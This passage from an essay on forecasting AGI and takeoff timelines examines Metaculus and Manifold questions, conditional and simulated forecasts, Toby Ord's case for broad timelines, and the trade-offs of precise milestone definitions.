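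The forecast duration also depends on the end event. In October 2025 the median forecast gap from weak AGI to a superintelligent *oracle*, an AI that answers questions, was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than the gap to superintelligent AI in general.

Metaculus forecasts don't always fit together. Adding the 28-month gap to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI, November 2030. Part of the reason may be that the sum of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the sum. The forecasts also come from different groups, since 357 people answered the question about the gap and about 1,900 answered the one about general AI. Metaculus also requires a general AI to have robotics skills, so a superintelligence that exists only in software could come first.

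Another question concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any previous year. In July 2026 the median on Metaculus was 3.35 years. When the median was 3.4 years, the quartiles were −1.56 and 13.9, so forecasters gave at least a 25% chance that the two events would happen in the opposite order. The question's title alone doesn't show whether a positive number means that AGI comes first, though that is the more natural guess. A forecast of a gap should state which order counts as positive.

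Such questions are hard to settle. The one casens wrote stays open until 2150, and Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be …* (2020), the question about oracles, is scheduled to resolve in 2300. Both could resolve much sooner, but people who expect a long takeoff may never find out how well they did.

Other questions may close too early. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) closes in January 2036. Five years won't have passed by then if AGI arrives after January 2031, which is only two months later than Metaculus' own median for general AI. The question's 1% forecast is also hard to interpret because, if humans were extinct, nobody could reward a correct "yes".

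The question *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* on Manifold, where people bet with play money, combines several durations. It requires both superintelligence and disruptive change in the world within six months of the first AGI. In early 2026 the market price implied a 20% chance of this before 2030. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 and superintelligence a week later would have bet against "before 2030", and so would someone who expected AGI in 2027 and a ten-year takeoff. The prices were also inconsistent, with "before 2025" slightly higher than "before 2026", although anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026.

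Another question on Manifold uses monthly polls of its users to decide when AGI and superintelligence have arrived, without defining AGI. This avoids arguments about wording, but it measures the time between two changes in users' opinion rather than between the events themselves. If users took two years to recognise AGI but recognised superintelligence immediately, a takeoff of 30 months would be recorded as six months.

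### Asking about the whole path

An interviewer can find out what someone expects overall by asking when human-level AI will arrive, then how long takeoff will last *if* it arrives before 2030, in the 2030s, or later. The interviewer can ask about the point of no return in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a joint distribution like the "forecaster's probability" column above, without assuming that the timescales are independent.

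Conditional questions can also separate how dangerous AI is from when it arrives. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on …* (2022) asks how large that risk would be if AGI arrived in each of several periods. In October 2025, the forecasts listed beside the question by casens were 40% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029 and 29% if it arrived in the 2030s. Metaculus has shown 16% for arrival in 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99.

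Two people can accept all four figures and still reach different overall risks, solely because they expect AGI at different times. If one gives the four periods probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other gives them 5%, 25%, 35% and 35%, their overall risks are about 29% and 20%. But the figures don't show that deliberately delaying AGI would make it safer, since forecasters may be picturing AGI that comes late only because it is hard to build.

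That same month, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This is compatible with a 40% chance of existential catastrophe, because such a catastrophe can leave survivors and can take more than five years.

The number of conditional questions grows quickly, since three possible answers for each of four durations make 81 paths. A simulation can handle many more. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website showing results from running Davidson's takeoff model with 10,000 sets of inputs. Each run produces a complete path, so forecasters can measure the gap between two milestones within each run and then summarise the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, credits Davidson with modelling what happens after AGI instead of stopping at its arrival.

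A simulation can also use evidence about one milestone to update the forecasts for later ones. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast dates moved later. This happened because, although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, the speed-up was growing even faster in most of the futures that reached 1.7 by November.

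The joint distribution depends on the model's assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumed in advance that AIs which improve quickly at coding would also tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments. Its results link early arrival to fast takeoff partly because of that assumption, so the link isn't independent evidence against Kokotajlo's suspicion.

### How broad should the forecasts be?

In 2026 Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that such AI is 3 to 100 years away.

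Ord has two main reasons for favoring a broad forecast. Well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires great confidence that many of them are wrong. Many of these people also have broad forecasts themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. He put the chance that it would arrive in the next presidential term at 35%, higher than for any other term, so by his forecast a government that planned only for that term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

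Ord also thinks forecasters communicate badly when they name a single year. They may hope listeners will understand it as a median, but he thinks most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Ord's argument from disagreement works only if the experts are forecasting the same event. He contrasts Amodei, who expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, with Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was then 2045. Ord warns that some of that difference could come from the definitions. Forecasters should choose a milestone before letting disagreement about it widen their forecasts. The 2023 exchange between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil supports his argument better, because they forecast the same event and their medians still ranged from 4 to 40 years.

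Forecasts have moved earlier since Ord wrote, but the disagreement remains. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Much like Ord, he concludes that a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen after 2027, or only when they happen in 2027.

Both of Ord's reasons also apply to takeoff. People disagree about it at least as much, and nobody has ever observed one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A takeoff forecast can be broad without covering a century. A range from three months to ten years spans a factor of 40, slightly more than the factor of about 33 in Ord's range of 3 to 100 years.

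Much of the uncertainty comes from quantities that nobody has measured well. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model to include AI's ability to judge whether a gain on a test reflects a real improvement. In this version, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI gets better at this as quickly as at other parts of research, and in February 2029 if it improves one sixth as fast.

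Chance also affects how long a takeoff lasts. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models accelerating growth that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Without randomness, growth would become infinite after 16.65 months. If progress comes from many small ideas, the actual time will be close to that, but if it comes from a few large ones, the time could be much shorter or longer. As the takeoff proceeds, the uncertainty stays just as large relative to the time left, even if everything else about the process is known. People in the middle of a takeoff might therefore do better to tie their plans to the current doubling time than to a calendar date.

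Forecasters have even more reason to make a broad forecast for the point of no return, because people may not notice when they pass it, so forecasters might get no feedback even afterwards. They should also assign some probability to the point never coming.

A broad forecast is less reassuring for long projects during takeoff than before it. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. But if the median takeoff lasts 9 to 18 months, a project that needs two years of takeoff keeps less than half of its expected value.

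Someone who can't narrow the forecast can check whether a conclusion depends on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competing AI companies and gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race and 6% if they coordinate, assuming a full-speed takeoff of 18 months. With a takeoff of 36 months and a refitted model, the figures are 75% and 4%. People who accept the model's other assumptions don't have to agree about the length of takeoff to see the case for coordination.

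### The costs of precision

An AI can meet a precise definition without being what people had in mind, or fail to meet it for a trivial reason. To count as weakly general on Metaculus, an AI has to pass a Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the math section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams. Data taken from much of the internet probably includes more, so an AI trained on it might not qualify even if it could solve Millennium Prize problems.

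Some people worry that Metaculus' stricter definition of AGI is still too weak. In April 2026, traders on a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of that at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets Metaculus' criteria. Even a precise test can leave people relying on someone's judgement, so forecasters should name the judge in advance.

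A measure can also stop tracking what people care about. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used to extrapolate METR's time horizon to estimate when coding would be fully automated. But as Lifland and colleagues admit, nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. METR also has to pay people to complete ever longer tasks for comparison, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that it would have largely given up by 2027. An AI that gets better at some tasks can also receive a shorter time horizon because of how METR fits its curve. The AI Futures Project has since added coding uplift and revenue as measures. This probably improves the forecasts, but makes them harder to compare with earlier ones.

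Vivid detail can also make a forecast seem more certain than it is. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be as concrete as possible in *AI 2027*, though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. Seven months later they added a note saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

Long definitions are also hard to remember and repeat, and vaguer terms are sometimes good enough. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers planning a route from the valley can usefully talk about being in or above the cloud, but once they reach the mist they may argue for an hour about whether they are inside it. Rough definitions are good enough for someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2060. But people could easily disagree by more than a year about when each has arrived, so someone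 who expects them in 2027 and 2028 needs much sharper definitions.
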